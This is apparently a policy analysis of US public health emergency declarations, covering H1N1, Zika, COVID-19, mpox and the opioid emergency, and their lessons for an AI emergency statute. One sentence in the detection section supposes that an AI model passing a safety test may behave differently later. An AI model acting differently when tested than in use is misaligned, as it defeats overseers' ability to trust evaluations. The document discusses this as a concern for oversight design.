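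DEA cited 169 reports made to FDA from 2023 to October 2026 of harm involving 7-OH, of which 154 were serious and 21 involved deaths. The reports do not establish that 7-OH alone caused each death, so they are suggestive evidence, but readers can see what DEA relied on.

The orders apply to anyone who makes, sells, imports, studies or possesses the substances, and anyone who does so without registration faces criminal penalties. Shops may not sell a schedule I drug to the public. Congress barred direct judicial review of temporary scheduling orders, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a defendant prosecuted under such an order can challenge it in the criminal case.

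Temporary scheduling has a stated test, required factors, a second department's opinion and a fixed end date. Section 319 lacks each of these or has it only in a weaker form. The difference makes sense, since people who lose a business or face prison because of a finding have a much stronger claim to be given reasons than a hospital that receives a waiver.

### Ending the COVID-19 declaration

Congress can make a section 319 declaration far more powerful by tying new laws to it, as it did repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it offered to raise the federal share of most Medicaid costs by 6.2 percentage points for states that kept people enrolled until the end of the month in which the emergency ended. It also required private insurers to cover COVID-19 tests without charge while the declaration lasted. It let Medicare waive its usual limits on telehealth, and in 2021 it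 let Medicare pay ambulance services that responded to 911 calls even if local pandemic protocols kept them from taking the patient to a hospital. The U.S. Code ties the telehealth and ambulance provisions to the declaration of 31 January 2020 and its renewals, so they would not return in a new pandemic unless Congress acted again.

These links spared Congress from guessing how long the pandemic would last, but they also gave the Secretary strong reasons to keep renewing the declaration. Enrolment in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program rose from about 71 million in February 2020 to more than 94 million in early 2023. HHS estimated in August 2022 that about 15 million people would leave the programmes once states resumed normal eligibility checks. President Biden said the next month that the pandemic was over, but HHS kept the declaration in force for nearly eight more months.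 When House Republicans proposed ending it immediately in January 2023, the White House warned of chaos for hospitals and states and set 11 May as the end date.

By then Congress had removed the largest obstacle to ending the declaration. A December 2022 law let states resume removing people from Medicaid from April 2023, whether or not the declaration was still in force, and phased out the extra funding over the rest of the year. It also extended the Medicare telehealth rules to the end of 2024. The declaration's end in May therefore did not itself cause anyone to lose Medicaid coverage. It did end the 20% increase in Medicare payments for hospital patients with COVID-19 and the requirement for free tests.

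The Medicaid removals were larger than HHS had expected. States removed more than 25 million people by late 2024, most of them over missing paperwork or similar problems, though many later re-enrolled. The delay had made the problem worse, because states had three years of eligibility checks to catch up on. It had also made the reason for renewing the declaration unclear. Section 319 lets the Secretary renew a declaration because an emergency still exists, and it does not mention whether states are ready to lose federal money. By late 2022 an outsider could not tell whether the declaration was being renewed because of the emergency or because states were not ready for it to end.

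### Powers an AI statute would need

If Congress copied section 319 for AI, an official could declare an emergency over a dangerous model, but the developer could keep running it. For a declaration to restrict an AI system, its statute must authorize officials to order restrictions and must set penalties for ignoring those orders.

The eviction case suggests that Congress should name those powers. An official might need to order a developer to stop offering a model, order data-centre operators to shut down copies of it, or forbid anyone to transfer its weights, the numerical values that make it work. A clause allowing any "necessary" measure might not be enough to authorize these orders, because a model with hundreds of millions of users has the kind of economic significance that led the majority to demand clear words from Congress. A company would have good reason to argue, as the landlords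 did, that the law didn't authorize the order.

Temporary scheduling is a better guide to the scope of such an order because it applies to everyone who holds the substance. An AI order would need the same reach if other people had copied the model. However, the month's notice that temporary scheduling requires would be too slow. That delay is tolerable for gummies sold in shops, but a model that is breaking into computer networks could do most of its damage in that time. Congress could let an official act immediately for a few days, and require notice and another department's opinion for anything longer. It could also borrow the graded time limits of section 1135, allowing a few days for a complete shutdown and longer for a duty to report incidents or limit access.

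## When emergencies were declared for H1N1, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox

Critics have called some federal health emergencies late and others exaggerated. A Section 319 declaration gives officials only limited powers, so a late one does harm only if they needed one of those powers and could not get it another way. The table compares H1N1 influenza (swine flu), Zika in Puerto Rico, COVID-19, and mpox, which officials then called monkeypox. In each case, the HHS Secretary acted after WHO had declared a "public health emergency of international concern", its formal global alarm.

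| | H1N1 influenza | Zika (Puerto Rico) | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 April 2009: US testing finds a new virus | Mid-2015: virus spreads to the Americas | 31 December 2019: China reports a cluster of cases | 7 May 2022: WHO learns of a case in Britain |
| First US case | 15 April 2009 | 31 December 2015 | 21 January 2020 | 18 May 2022 |
| WHO alarm | 25 April 2009 | 1 February 2016 | 30 January 2020 | 23 July 2022 |
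| Section 319 declaration | 26 April 2009 | 12 August 2016 | 31 January 2020 | 4 August 2022 |
| US cases known that day | 20, rising to 40 by evening | 10,690 in Puerto Rico | 7 | More than 6,600 |
| US deaths known that day | None | At least 1 in Puerto Rico | None | None |
| Days from first US case to declaration | 11 | 225 | 10 | 78 |
| Days from WHO alarm to declaration | 1 | 193 | 1 | 12 |

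The first Zika case is the first person known to have caught the virus in Puerto Rico. The mpox count dates from the day before the declaration.

### H1N1 influenza, April 2009

Researchers found the H1N1 virus partly by luck. On 15 April 2009, tests revealed a virus new to humans in a 10-year-old in California who was a patient in a clinical study that tested for flu. Two days later, CDC confirmed the same virus in an 8-year-old who lived about 130 miles away and whose sample came from a flu surveillance project. According to CDC's *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010), the children had no known connection, so CDC suspected that people were already passing the virus to each other. The United States reported the cases to WHO on 18 April under the International Health Regulations, an agreement that requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks.

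On 21 April CDC asked state laboratories for every influenza A sample they could not identify. Within a day, hospitals in southern California had found three more cases. On 23 April Texas reported two, and CDC found the virus in seven of 14 samples from Mexico. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 25 April.

Charles Johnson, the acting HHS Secretary, declared the emergency the next day. HHS (2009) counted 20 confirmed cases in five states and no US deaths. The total had reached 40 by seven that evening, with all the new cases in New York City, according to CDC's *Swine Flu Update* (2009). Johnson notified the Senate majority leader the same day, well within the 48-hour limit, in a one-sentence letter that repeated the finding (Johnson, 2009, *Memo on DHHS letterhead Re Declaration of a Public Health Emergency*).

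FDA needed this declaration to issue EUAs, because the law that separated EUAs from section 319 did not pass until 2013. *Legal Authority for Implementation of a Federal Public Health and Medical Services Response*, an HHS guide from that period, lists emergency use among the powers that a declaration made available. The signed determination (HHS, 2009) describes an emergency that "affects or has significant potential to affect national security". Johnson evidently chose those words because the EUA law then required them.

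FDA authorized CDC's new test on 28 April, and CDC began shipping kits on 1 May. State laboratories could already tell that a flu virus was unusual, but only CDC could confirm that it was the new one. Between 23 April and 31 May, CDC analysed about 5,000 samples, five times as many as in a similar period of 2008. The emergency use authorizations also let doctors give the antiviral drug oseltamivir to babies under one and treat patients who had been ill for more than two days. Declaring the emergency two weeks later would have delayed all of this.

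HHS did not need to declare an emergency over H1N1 to release antivirals from the national stockpile. But Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told a White House briefing that the declaration allowed the government to release a quarter of the stockpile's 50 million antiviral courses, according to CIDRAP News' *US swine flu cases rise as feds call health emergency* (2009).

The declaration also did not speed up vaccine production, the slowest part of the response. CDC was already developing a virus for the vaccine by 21 April, but manufacturers had to grow it in chicken eggs. Anne Schuchat of CDC said on the day of the declaration that a vaccine would take several months, and the first doses arrived in October. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that governments had lost credibility because much less vaccine arrived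 that month than federal officials had led people to expect.

### The complaint that officials overstated H1N1

The better-known complaint about H1N1 is that officials overreacted. Most Americans who caught the virus recovered without going to hospital. By 1 May, CDC's laboratories had found none of the genetic markers that scientists associated with the deadly 1918 flu. WHO still declared a pandemic on 11 June, because the virus had spread to more parts of the world, not because it had become more dangerous. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, criticized WHO and European health authorities for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It objected to the pandemic declaration and to what governments did in response, including buying vaccine, but not to section 319.

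From the first day, US officials presented the swine flu declaration as a precaution. Napolitano called it "standard operating procedure", according to PBS's *U.S. Declares Public Health Emergency over Swine Flu Outbreak* (2009). She also compared it to a declaration made before a hurricane that "may not actually hit", as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *US declares public health emergency over swine flu fears*. Johnson said it gave HHS flexibility while officials learned more about the virus. Schuchat said she feared that Americans would die, although none were yet known to have died.

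CDC later estimated that the H1N1 virus killed about 12,500 people in the United States in its first year. WHO had recorded 17,798 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide by April 2010, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Year One of H1N1 Showed System's Effectiveness, Frieden Says* (2010). Thomas Frieden, CDC's director since 2009, was by then defending the response, including how fast CDC had isolated the virus and sent strains to vaccine makers.

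The hurricane comparison is a good defence of the original declaration. The declaration forced nobody to do anything, so little would have been lost if the virus had died out. The defence is weaker for the last of the four renewals on ASPR's list, which the Secretary signed on 22 March 2010, because flu activity was low that spring and officials knew much more about the virus by then.

### Zika in Puerto Rico, August 2016

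Zika usually causes mild illness or none, but infection during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. Puerto Rico reported its first locally acquired case on 31 December 2015, and WHO declared its emergency on 1 February 2016 over birth defects associated with the virus, according to CDC's *Local Transmission of Zika Virus*. The outbreak was accelerating by early summer. *Ongoing Zika Virus Transmission* (Adams, Bello-Pagan and Lozier, 2016) reported that the share of tests coming back positive had reached 64% in June and that one person had died by 7 July.

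HHS Secretary Sylvia Burwell declared a public health emergency over Zika in Puerto Rico on 12 August 2016, at the request of the island's governor, Alejandro García Padilla. Puerto Rico had confirmed 10,690 cases by that day, 1,035 of them in pregnant women, according to Infection Control Today's *HHS Declares a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico* (2016).

The true number of infections was far higher. *Use of Blood Donor Screening Data to Estimate Zika Virus Incidence* (Chevalier, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2017) estimated that about 469,000 people, or 13% of the population, caught the virus between 3 April and 12 August. The estimate was based on tests that blood banks had been running on every donation since April to keep the virus out of the blood supply, which found it in 190 of 21,468 donors. It depends heavily on how long the virus stays in the blood, which scientists did not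 know well. Assuming 21 days instead of about ten reduces the estimate to about 215,000, still more than 20 times the number of reported infections.

Congressional Research Service's *The Zika Outbreak Is Declared a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico* reports that HHS said the declaration would let the island apply for federal grants to hire and train unemployed people for mosquito control and public education, and ask to move health workers on federally funded programmes to the Zika response. The grants usually follow a presidential disaster declaration under the Stafford Act, but there had been none for Zika. The law also allows them for an emergency "of national significance" recognized by the responsible federal agency. HHS's determination (2016) uses that phrase, probably because HHS had the grants in mind.

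*U.S. Declares Public Health Emergency In Puerto Rico Over Zika* (KFF Health News) noted, in its summary of a New York Times report, that the declaration came more than six months after WHO's and that its likely effect was unclear. Both criticisms were fair. *Epidemiologic and spatiotemporal trends of Zika Virus disease during the 2016 epidemic* (Sharp, Quandelacy and colleagues, 2020) found that reported cases peaked in mid-August, at 2,542 in one week, and then fell steadily. Data from blood donors suggest that infections stopped rising even earlier. The share of donors with the virus rose from 0.3% in April to 1.2% in June and was about the same in July. Puerto Rico therefore became eligible for money to hire mosquito-control workers just as the epidemic was about to decline.

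An earlier declaration would have made both powers available when they could still have helped, because mosquito control on the island had faltered and cases did not rise sharply until the second quarter of 2016. No one knows how many infections a few hundred extra workers would have prevented, and a declaration would not have supplied the $1.9 billion the administration had requested from Congress in February. Other help did not depend on the declaration, since FDA had been authorizing Zika tests for emergency use since February and HHS had shipped blood products in March, as The Hospitalist reported.

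### COVID-19, January 2020

Chinese officials reported a cluster of severe respiratory illness in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The first confirmed US case followed on 21 January 2020, according to Patel, Jernigan and colleagues (2020) in *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance*. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, and HHS Secretary Alex Azar declared one for the US the next day. He began the announcement by referring to WHO's decision, as quoted by Morse in *HHS Secretary Alex Azar declares coronavirus a public health emergency*. CDC (2020) confirmed the seventh US case that day, when the country had no known deaths from the disease.

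The determination published by HHS (2020) dates the emergency from 27 January but does not explain why. Its main immediate effect was to let states ask to reassign health workers on federally funded programmes, according to the announcement reproduced by HSToday. Azar stressed that the risk to the public "remains low".

The government took more forceful measures under other powers. On the day of the declaration, CDC ordered a 14-day quarantine for 195 people who had been evacuated from Wuhan, its first such order in more than 50 years. Nancy Messonnier, who led CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that officials "would rather be remembered for overreacting than underreacting" (CDC (2020)).

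The section 319 declaration came ten days after the first case, which is fast, and an earlier one would have gained little. An international panel set up by WHO concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared its emergency by 22 January 2020, when its advisers first met. The panel was more critical of what governments did afterwards, and called February a lost month.

Testing was a large part of what went wrong in the United States that month. CDC had published instructions for its test on 24 January, but FDA could authorize the test only after Azar made a separate finding on 4 February, which HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020) records. Azar could have made that finding earlier without a section 319 declaration, but that would have saved days at most. CDC's first kits then failed in many state laboratories, which delayed testing by weeks. An earlier section 319 declaration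 would not have brought forward the Medicare waivers either, because those also required a declaration by the President.

The case count was also low partly because CDC was testing mainly travellers and contacts of known patients. Nine of the first 11 patients had travelled from Wuhan, and the other two were close contacts of known patients. Eight of the nine travellers were found because they felt ill and saw a doctor. By 1 February airport staff had screened 3,099 passengers from Wuhan and referred five for medical checks, one of whom tested positive. CDC therefore had little evidence about whether the virus was spreading among other people, but Messonnier told the public that it was "not spreading in your communities".

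### Mpox, August 2022

Britain reported a case of mpox to WHO on 7 May 2022, and the first US case followed on 18 May. WHO declared an emergency on 23 July. CDC's count on 3 August was more than 6,600 cases, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS declares US monkeypox outbreak public health emergency* (2022). HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra signed a declaration the next day. The declaration, as published by HHS (2022), refers only to cases "across multiple states".

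Becerra declared mpox a public health emergency amid growing calls from health officials around the country, according to *Biden administration declares monkeypox a public health emergency* (Kekatos, Mitropoulos and colleagues, 2022). The administration was also facing criticism over vaccine availability. *U.S. to declare health emergency over monkeypox outbreak* (Miller, Stobbe and Balsamo) reported that the announcement would free up money, but Congress had left the Public Health Emergency Fund empty for years.

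The practical gain from the 2022 mpox declaration was better access to data. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Bolsters Monkeypox Response; HHS Secretary Becerra Declares Public Health Emergency* (2022) explains that 51 states and other jurisdictions had already agreed to give CDC data on vaccinations, and that the declaration might persuade the rest to sign. The declaration also allowed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to collect data on testing and hospital admissions. AAMC's *HHS declares monkeypox public health emergency* reports that Robert Fenton, whom President Biden had just appointed to coordinate the response, said the declaration would also help officials explore ways to deliver vaccines and treatments faster.

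An earlier mpox declaration would have given the government useful data on hospital admissions in June or July, but it would not have produced more vaccine. Supply was already growing quickly before the declaration. HHS had shipped about 602,000 doses by 4 August, 266,000 of them in the previous week. It also arranged for 150,000 doses due in November to arrive in September. FDA was considering a way to get up to five doses from each vial, but that depended on a separate EUA finding, which Becerra made on 9 August. Critics who wanted more people vaccinated sooner had a stronger case against the timing of that finding than against the timing of the section 319 declaration.

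### Why two declarations were fast and two were slow

Secretaries declared emergencies over seven cases of COVID-19 and 20 of H1N1 but waited for thousands of cases of mpox and Zika, so the number of cases does not explain the timing. H1N1 and COVID-19 were new viruses that spread through the air, and officials could not rule out a catastrophe. Scientists had known about Zika and mpox for decades. The worst effects of Zika fell on unborn children, and most US mpox patients were gay or bisexual men, so officials may have thought targeted programmes would be enough.

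In three of the four cases, the US declaration also came soon after WHO's. But the WHO date is a poor measure of whether the United States was slow, because WHO can be late itself. Its advisers met in June 2022 to consider mpox and recommended waiting. Becerra declared the mpox emergency 12 days after WHO did, but 78 days after the first US case.

A Secretary cannot act until surveillance detects an outbreak, but may still delay after that. HHS knew about Zika in Puerto Rico for more than seven months before declaring an emergency. Reported cases understated the epidemic, but by July CDC had published evidence that the outbreak was widespread and accelerating.

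### Who would detect a dangerous AI system

Declaring an AI emergency would depend even more than declaring a public health emergency on who detects the danger and whether they have to report it. In 2009, CDC received samples from laboratories and hospitals that had no reason to hide a new flu virus. An AI developer usually runs many of the tests on its own model and holds the records of how people use it, and it could lose a lot of money if those records led to a shutdown. If the developer had no legal duty to report, officials might learn of the danger only after someone outside the company had been harmed.

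CDC's request of 21 April 2009 is a useful precedent for a reporting duty. CDC asked laboratories for every influenza A sample they could not identify, whether or not they thought it was dangerous. A rule for AI could similarly require developers to report within hours any serious behavior they cannot explain, so that they would have no excuse to wait until they understood the cause. Hospitals, banks and cloud-computing companies would also need a place to report, since they might notice an attack before the developer did.

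Reports of harm would still miss many cases. Most people with Zika never saw a doctor, and blood banks found infected donors only because they tested every donation. Complaints are just as unlikely to reveal a criminal who is using a model to prepare an attack. Regulators could require developers to check a random sample of their models' activity, although this would involve examining the work of many innocent users.

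Messonnier warned in January 2020 that a negative coronavirus test did not show that an evacuee was safe, because nobody knew how well the test worked in people without symptoms. Similarly, an AI model that passes a safety test may behave differently later, especially if the test did not resemble how people use the model.

The Zika case suggests that Congress should set a deadline for the official as well as the developer. An AI statute could adapt the 45-day limit that follows a military determination, giving the official only a few days after a serious report to decide whether to act. It could also require written reasons if the official decides not to.

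Declaring an emergency quickly would be harder to defend if the declaration itself shut down an AI model. Napolitano could compare the H1N1 declaration to preparing for a hurricane because it placed almost no burden on the public. A company ordered to withdraw its main product after 20 unconfirmed reports would not accept that comparison. Congress could provide that an early finding only obliges the developer to preserve its records and admit government investigators, and require stronger evidence for a shutdown order.

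## The 2017 opioid emergency and slow-building crises

The opioid crisis had no first US case from which critics could count the days until the Secretary acted, as H1N1, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox did. Overdose deaths began climbing in the 1990s with prescription painkillers, and heroin and illicit fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, later drove them higher, according to the Washington Examiner's *Overdose deaths fell to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, CDC says* (2026). Nearly 64,000 Americans died of overdoses in the year before the declaration, three times the 1999 rate, as Pacific Standard's *One Year After Trump Declared Opioid Addiction a Public-Health Emergency, What’s Changed?* (2018) reported. Eric Hargan, the acting HHS Secretary, declared the emergency on 26 October 2017, though much the same trend would have supported a declaration years earlier.

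### Why the administration chose section 319

President Trump set up a commission on the opioid crisis on 29 March 2017. In an interim report on 31 July, the commission urged him to declare a national emergency under either the Public Health Service Act or the Stafford Act. Trump said on 10 August that the crisis was an emergency, but no one signed a declaration for another eleven weeks. Hargan then made one under section 319 at Trump's request, as HHS (2018) told the Senate Finance Committee.

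Trump did not make his own declaration under the Stafford Act or the National Emergencies Act, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Opioid Crisis* (2018). The reasons were probably practical. Stafford Act money mostly pays for rescue, shelter and rebuilding, and it was already in heavy demand after the four hurricanes and the California wildfires that ASPR lists between late August and mid-October 2017. The National Emergencies Act would have activated powers that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes, such as defence. Section 319 covers a "disease or disorder", which describes addiction well, and Hargan could use it without waiting for a governor's request.

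Without a matching presidential declaration, HHS could not issue section 1135 waivers. Hargan's declaration also brought almost no money, because the Public Health Emergency Fund held only about $57,000.

### What HHS used the declaration for

GAO identified 17 powers that officials could use during the emergency. By July 2018 they had used three.

HHS first waived the Paperwork Reduction Act to survey more than 13,000 doctors and other providers about how much buprenorphine they prescribed and what kept them from prescribing more. The waiver let HHS skip the usual review by the White House budget office. HHS sent out the survey in March 2018 and had more than 5,000 responses by April.

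The second power let the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) waive public notice when Louisiana and New Hampshire wanted to try new ways of covering addiction treatment through Medicaid. CMS must normally take public comments for 30 days and wait at least 45 days before it decides.

The third concerned research. Once the Secretary finds that a disease or disorder is a public health emergency, the National Institutes of Health must speed up its support for studies of that condition. In December 2017 the agency announced faster funding procedures for work on medicines to treat addiction and overdose.

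HHS could probably have done all three without a declaration, only more slowly. Officials gave GAO these reasons for leaving the other 14 powers unused:

| Reason | Powers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better suited to a short emergency or damaged infrastructure | 5 | Waiving grant rules after a disaster destroys a health department's building and data |
| No state or other eligible body asked | 3 | Moving state health workers to the response |
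| Officials could use other powers instead | 3 | Drawing on the Public Health Emergency Fund |
| Medicines might reach people who would misuse them | 2 | Shipping drugs without the usual tracing records |
| The power depended on the emergency fund | 1 | Giving supplies and staff in place of award money |
| The legal conditions did not exist | 1 | Raising Medicare's payment for a scarce drug |

The numbers add up to 15 because telemedicine prescribing appears under two reasons. Officials told GAO that federal law already allowed remote prescribing in some other circumstances, and that wider use might let more opioids reach people who should not have them. HHS and DEA used the telemedicine power for buprenorphine during COVID-19. HHS could have sought DEA's agreement to use it for the opioid emergency more than two years earlier. The pandemic changed the balance of risks by making clinic visits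 dangerous, but addicted patients in rural areas had trouble reaching a doctor well before 2020.

The list of uses does not seem to have grown much. When Kennedy renewed the declaration in March 2025, HHS said the department had relied on it for voluntary surveys, faster Medicaid projects and faster research, the same three uses GAO had found nearly seven years earlier.

### Thirty-five renewals

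Health secretaries had renewed the declaration 35 times by 7 August 2026, according to ASPR's list. Thirteen renewals came in Trump's first term, 16 under President Biden and six after Trump returned to office. The latest is dated 4 June 2026, so the next would be due in September. ASPR calls this the longest-running public health emergency in US history.

The renewal that Kennedy signed on 16 March 2026 is a single sentence, like the Hawaii renewals. The text HHS published renews Hargan's determination because of the "continued consequences of the opioid crisis affecting our nation", with no death count or new facts. Xavier Becerra, Biden's Health Secretary, used the same phrase in September 2024 (HHS 2024), so administrations of both parties have relied on this wording.

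HHS had better evidence than this, at least early on. In April 2018 one of its agencies, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), recommended renewing the emergency determination. GAO found that SAMHSA had cited rising deaths in 2017 and an increase of almost 30% over a year in emergency department visits for opioid overdoses. SAMHSA also argued that renewal would give HHS more time to consider how to use its emergency powers, which is an odd reason given that the emergency was already six months old.

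The grounds for renewal have changed since then. In 2018 officials pointed to a rising death toll. By March 2025 HHS was reporting a 25.5% fall in overdose deaths over a year, and it justified the renewal by the number of people still dying, about 150 a day. An emergency based on a rising toll should end once deaths have fallen steadily for some time, but ending one based on a high toll requires someone to decide what level is low enough. HHS did not name a level.

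### Overdose deaths before and after the declaration

The table shows overdose deaths from all drugs alongside the number of renewals. The figures for the peak and for 2019 come from the Washington Examiner, those for 2024 and 2025 from Becker's Behavioral Health's *Drug overdose deaths fall in 42 states*, and the last figure from CDC (2026). The recent figures are estimates, which CDC revises as more death records arrive.

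| Twelve-month period | Overdose deaths | Renewals by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the declaration | Nearly 64,000 | 0 |
| To October 2019 | About 69,000 | 8 |
| Peak, mid-2023 | More than 111,000 | 22 |
| 2024 | About 81,300 | 29 |
| 2025 | About 70,000 | 33 |
| To March 2026 | About 67,800 | 34 |

The overdose death rate fell from 33.7 per 100,000 people in June 2023 to 20.1 in February 2026, according to Post (2026), *The Deceleration That Refused to Die*. That is almost exactly the rate of December 2016, ten months before the declaration. Deaths involving opioids were also close to their earlier level, at about 44,600 in 2025 (ConsumerAffairs, *U.S. drug overdose deaths are falling*), compared with just over 42,000 in 2016. But overdose deaths still rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates,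 but some areas still struggling*). HHS could limit a renewal to the states that are getting worse, as it does with storms, but it has kept the emergency nationwide.

The rise and later fall in deaths are weak evidence of the declaration's effect, because it was in force during both. Deaths climbed for more than five years after Hargan signed it and then fell for more than two and a half, while the powers it made available stayed largely the same. It also covered the whole country, so there was no region without it to serve as a comparison. In October 2018 Alex Azar, by then Health Secretary, pointed to a slight downturn that had begun in late 2017 and credited federal and local efforts, according to Healthcare Dive (2018). A much larger rise followed, which would need explaining if the declaration had caused the downturn.

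Other changes are more plausible causes. Deaths rose sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began, as Filter's *Overdose Data Show Two Paths Within Western Corridor of Rising Deaths* (2026) notes. In March 2023, shortly before deaths peaked, the FDA approved the first over-the-counter spray of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. NHPR's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* says the cause of the decline is unclear, but reports that many experts credit the wider supply of naloxone and addiction medicines under Biden. Andres and Bretan (2026), in *Overdose Deaths Declining*, defend the Trump administration's strategy but concede that it is difficult to credit any single enforcement measure.

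Some of the causes may lie outside opioid policy. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that deaths involving cocaine and stimulants such as methamphetamine also fell in 2025, although one death can involve several drugs. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) summarizes a Johns Hopkins review that draws parallels with COVID-19 and with homicide, which also rose and then fell.

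### Arguments for and against keeping it

Supporters value the declaration mainly because it draws attention to the crisis and improves readiness. SAMHSA officials told GAO that it had spurred action across HHS and underlined the urgency of work already under way. The National Association of Counties welcomed the March 2025 renewal in *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis*, describing it as an extension of federal support for coordination, treatment and research. ASPR says the powers also help HHS prepare for an opioid attack, and cites the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used an opioid gas.

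The claim about attention is believable for October 2017, when the President announced the emergency at the White House, but much less so for the one-sentence renewals that a Secretary signs every three months. The point about attacks is also weak, since a Secretary could declare a new emergency within a day of an attack.

Critics complained early that officials did too little with their powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the GAO review with other Democrats, said the declaration had led to "almost no meaningful action" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2018)). GAO's findings support the claim that little was done more than the claim that officials were to blame. Officials may have been wrong about telemedicine, but waiving drug-tracing rules would have made little sense in an opioid crisis, and a power meant for wrecked buildings could not have been useful against addiction.

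Congress had more effect through ordinary laws. The SUPPORT Act, which Trump signed the day after Warren's statement, required state Medicaid programmes to cover medicines for opioid addiction. In December 2022 Congress abolished the special permission that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. Congress also provided money through normal budgets. Andres and Bretan report that SAMHSA awarded states about $1.5 billion for opioid programmes in 2025, more than 25,000 times what the emergency fund held in 2018.

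The declaration has probably had little effect on overdose deaths. It has also imposed little burden, since it compels nobody. Its main harm may be to weaken the idea of an emergency, because Secretaries of both parties have shown that they can keep one going for more than eight years without publishing a test for ending it.

### Gradual harms from AI

AI could cause harms that build up similarly. Fraud might become steadily more convincing, more teenagers might come to depend on chatbots for company, or doctors might slowly lose skills because they defer to an AI system. None of these harms would start on a particular day or be caused by a single model.

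An emergency finding could help officials measure such harms. For opioids they had death certificates, which often name the drug. They have no comparable record of whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide or a criminal used a particular model to write a scam. With a waiver like the one HHS used for its buprenorphine survey, an official could survey hospitals, schools and banks within weeks. But AI companies hold the best data, and section 319 gives officials no general power to demand it, so an AI statute would have to add one. A finding could also speed up research grants, and it would put an official's judgment of the harm on record.

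Ordinary legislation would be better for almost everything else. When a harm grows over years, Congress has time to hold hearings and consult people who benefit from the technology. The likely remedies, such as making banks refund fraud victims, setting age limits for chatbots or paying to retrain workers, need permanent rules and steady budgets. An emergency order against one company would achieve little if its users could switch to a rival the same day.

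A finding about a gradual harm would be dangerous if it allowed an official to shut down a model. The official could renew the finding every 90 days, as Secretaries have done with opioids, and hold that power over the whole industry for years. Congress could avoid this by letting findings about gradual harms authorize only data collection and research, and reserving shutdown orders for specific, urgent dangers. If a slow trend led to a sudden disaster, such as automated fraud that brought down a bank's payment system, the official could make a separate finding about that event.

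Congress could also require the official to state at the outset which measure would show that the emergency was over, and to publish the latest figure with each renewal. If Hargan had chosen the overdose death rate of December 2016 as the target, Kennedy would have had to explain in 2026 why the emergency should continue.

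## The Public Health Emergency Fund and declarations without money

A section 319 declaration lets HHS spend from the Public Health Emergency Fund, which Congress created in July 1983 through *Public Law 98-49* (1983). The fund is meant to pay for urgent needs until Congress can appropriate more money. It has been almost empty for decades, so a declaration usually gives HHS new legal powers but hardly any money.

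### What opens the fund and what it holds

Until 2019 the Secretary could use the fund only after declaring a public health emergency. That year Congress also allowed its use when the Secretary finds a "significant potential" for one, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Unspent money stays in the fund from year to year. The Secretary may spend it on almost anything a response needs, including disease surveillance and research on countermeasures, and must report the spending to Congress.

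Section 319(b) authorizes Congress to appropriate "such sums as may be necessary" for the Public Health Emergency Fund, but HHS gets no money for it until Congress passes a separate appropriation. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review that Congress ordered in 2019, found that Congress had appropriated money to the fund in only two years, 1987 and 1993. HHS last used the fund to respond to a 1993 outbreak of hantavirus, which spreads from rodents to people and causes lung disease.

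The $57,000 in the fund when the opioid emergency was declared came to about two cents for each of the nearly 2.6 million Americans addicted to opioids, according to The Intercept (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists a nearly unchanged balance of $56,508. HHS officials told GAO that this was too little to be useful in an emergency.

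Presidents have also rarely requested money for the fund. As Cook (2017) reported in *'Show me the money'*, an official said in October 2017 that no administration since 1993 had done so. Congress approved neither the $50 million that HHS requested for the 2024 fiscal year nor the $5 billion proposed in an earlier House bill.

### The infectious disease reserve

Congress has been more generous to a newer fund, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which the CDC Director can use.

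| | Public Health Emergency Fund | Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1983 | 2018 |
| Covers | Any public health emergency | Infectious disease only |
| What opens it | A section 319 declaration, or a finding of significant potential for an emergency | A section 319 declaration, or a finding that an infectious disease emergency could be imminent and could affect national security or Americans' health and security |
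| Years with appropriations | 1987 and 1993 | Every year from 2019 to 2026 |
| Balance reported in 2026 | $56,508 | $541.3 million |

The newer fund has received $875 million in total, including $600 million from two COVID-19 laws in 2020. Its regular appropriation has been $25 million in each of the last three years.

By May 2023 CDC had committed about $211 million of this money. It committed $104.4 million to COVID-19, for airport screening, quarantine and laboratory testing, $77.1 million to mpox, and $29.3 million to Ebola. Much of the Ebola money was to help health authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea trace contacts and vaccinate people.

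The option of acting on a potential emergency let the Secretary open the reserve for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before the section 319 declaration. The reserve was opened for mpox on 17 June 2022, almost seven weeks before the declaration. The mpox response therefore looks slower than it was if judged only by its declaration date.

Officials told GAO that they generally used the reserve when other funding was not available, to save money for future threats. HHS bought $472 million of mpox vaccine with money from Project BioShield and another countermeasure programme, although the reserve still held about $603 million at the end of September 2022. Officials said the two programmes would need more money later to remain effective.

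### What officials told GAO

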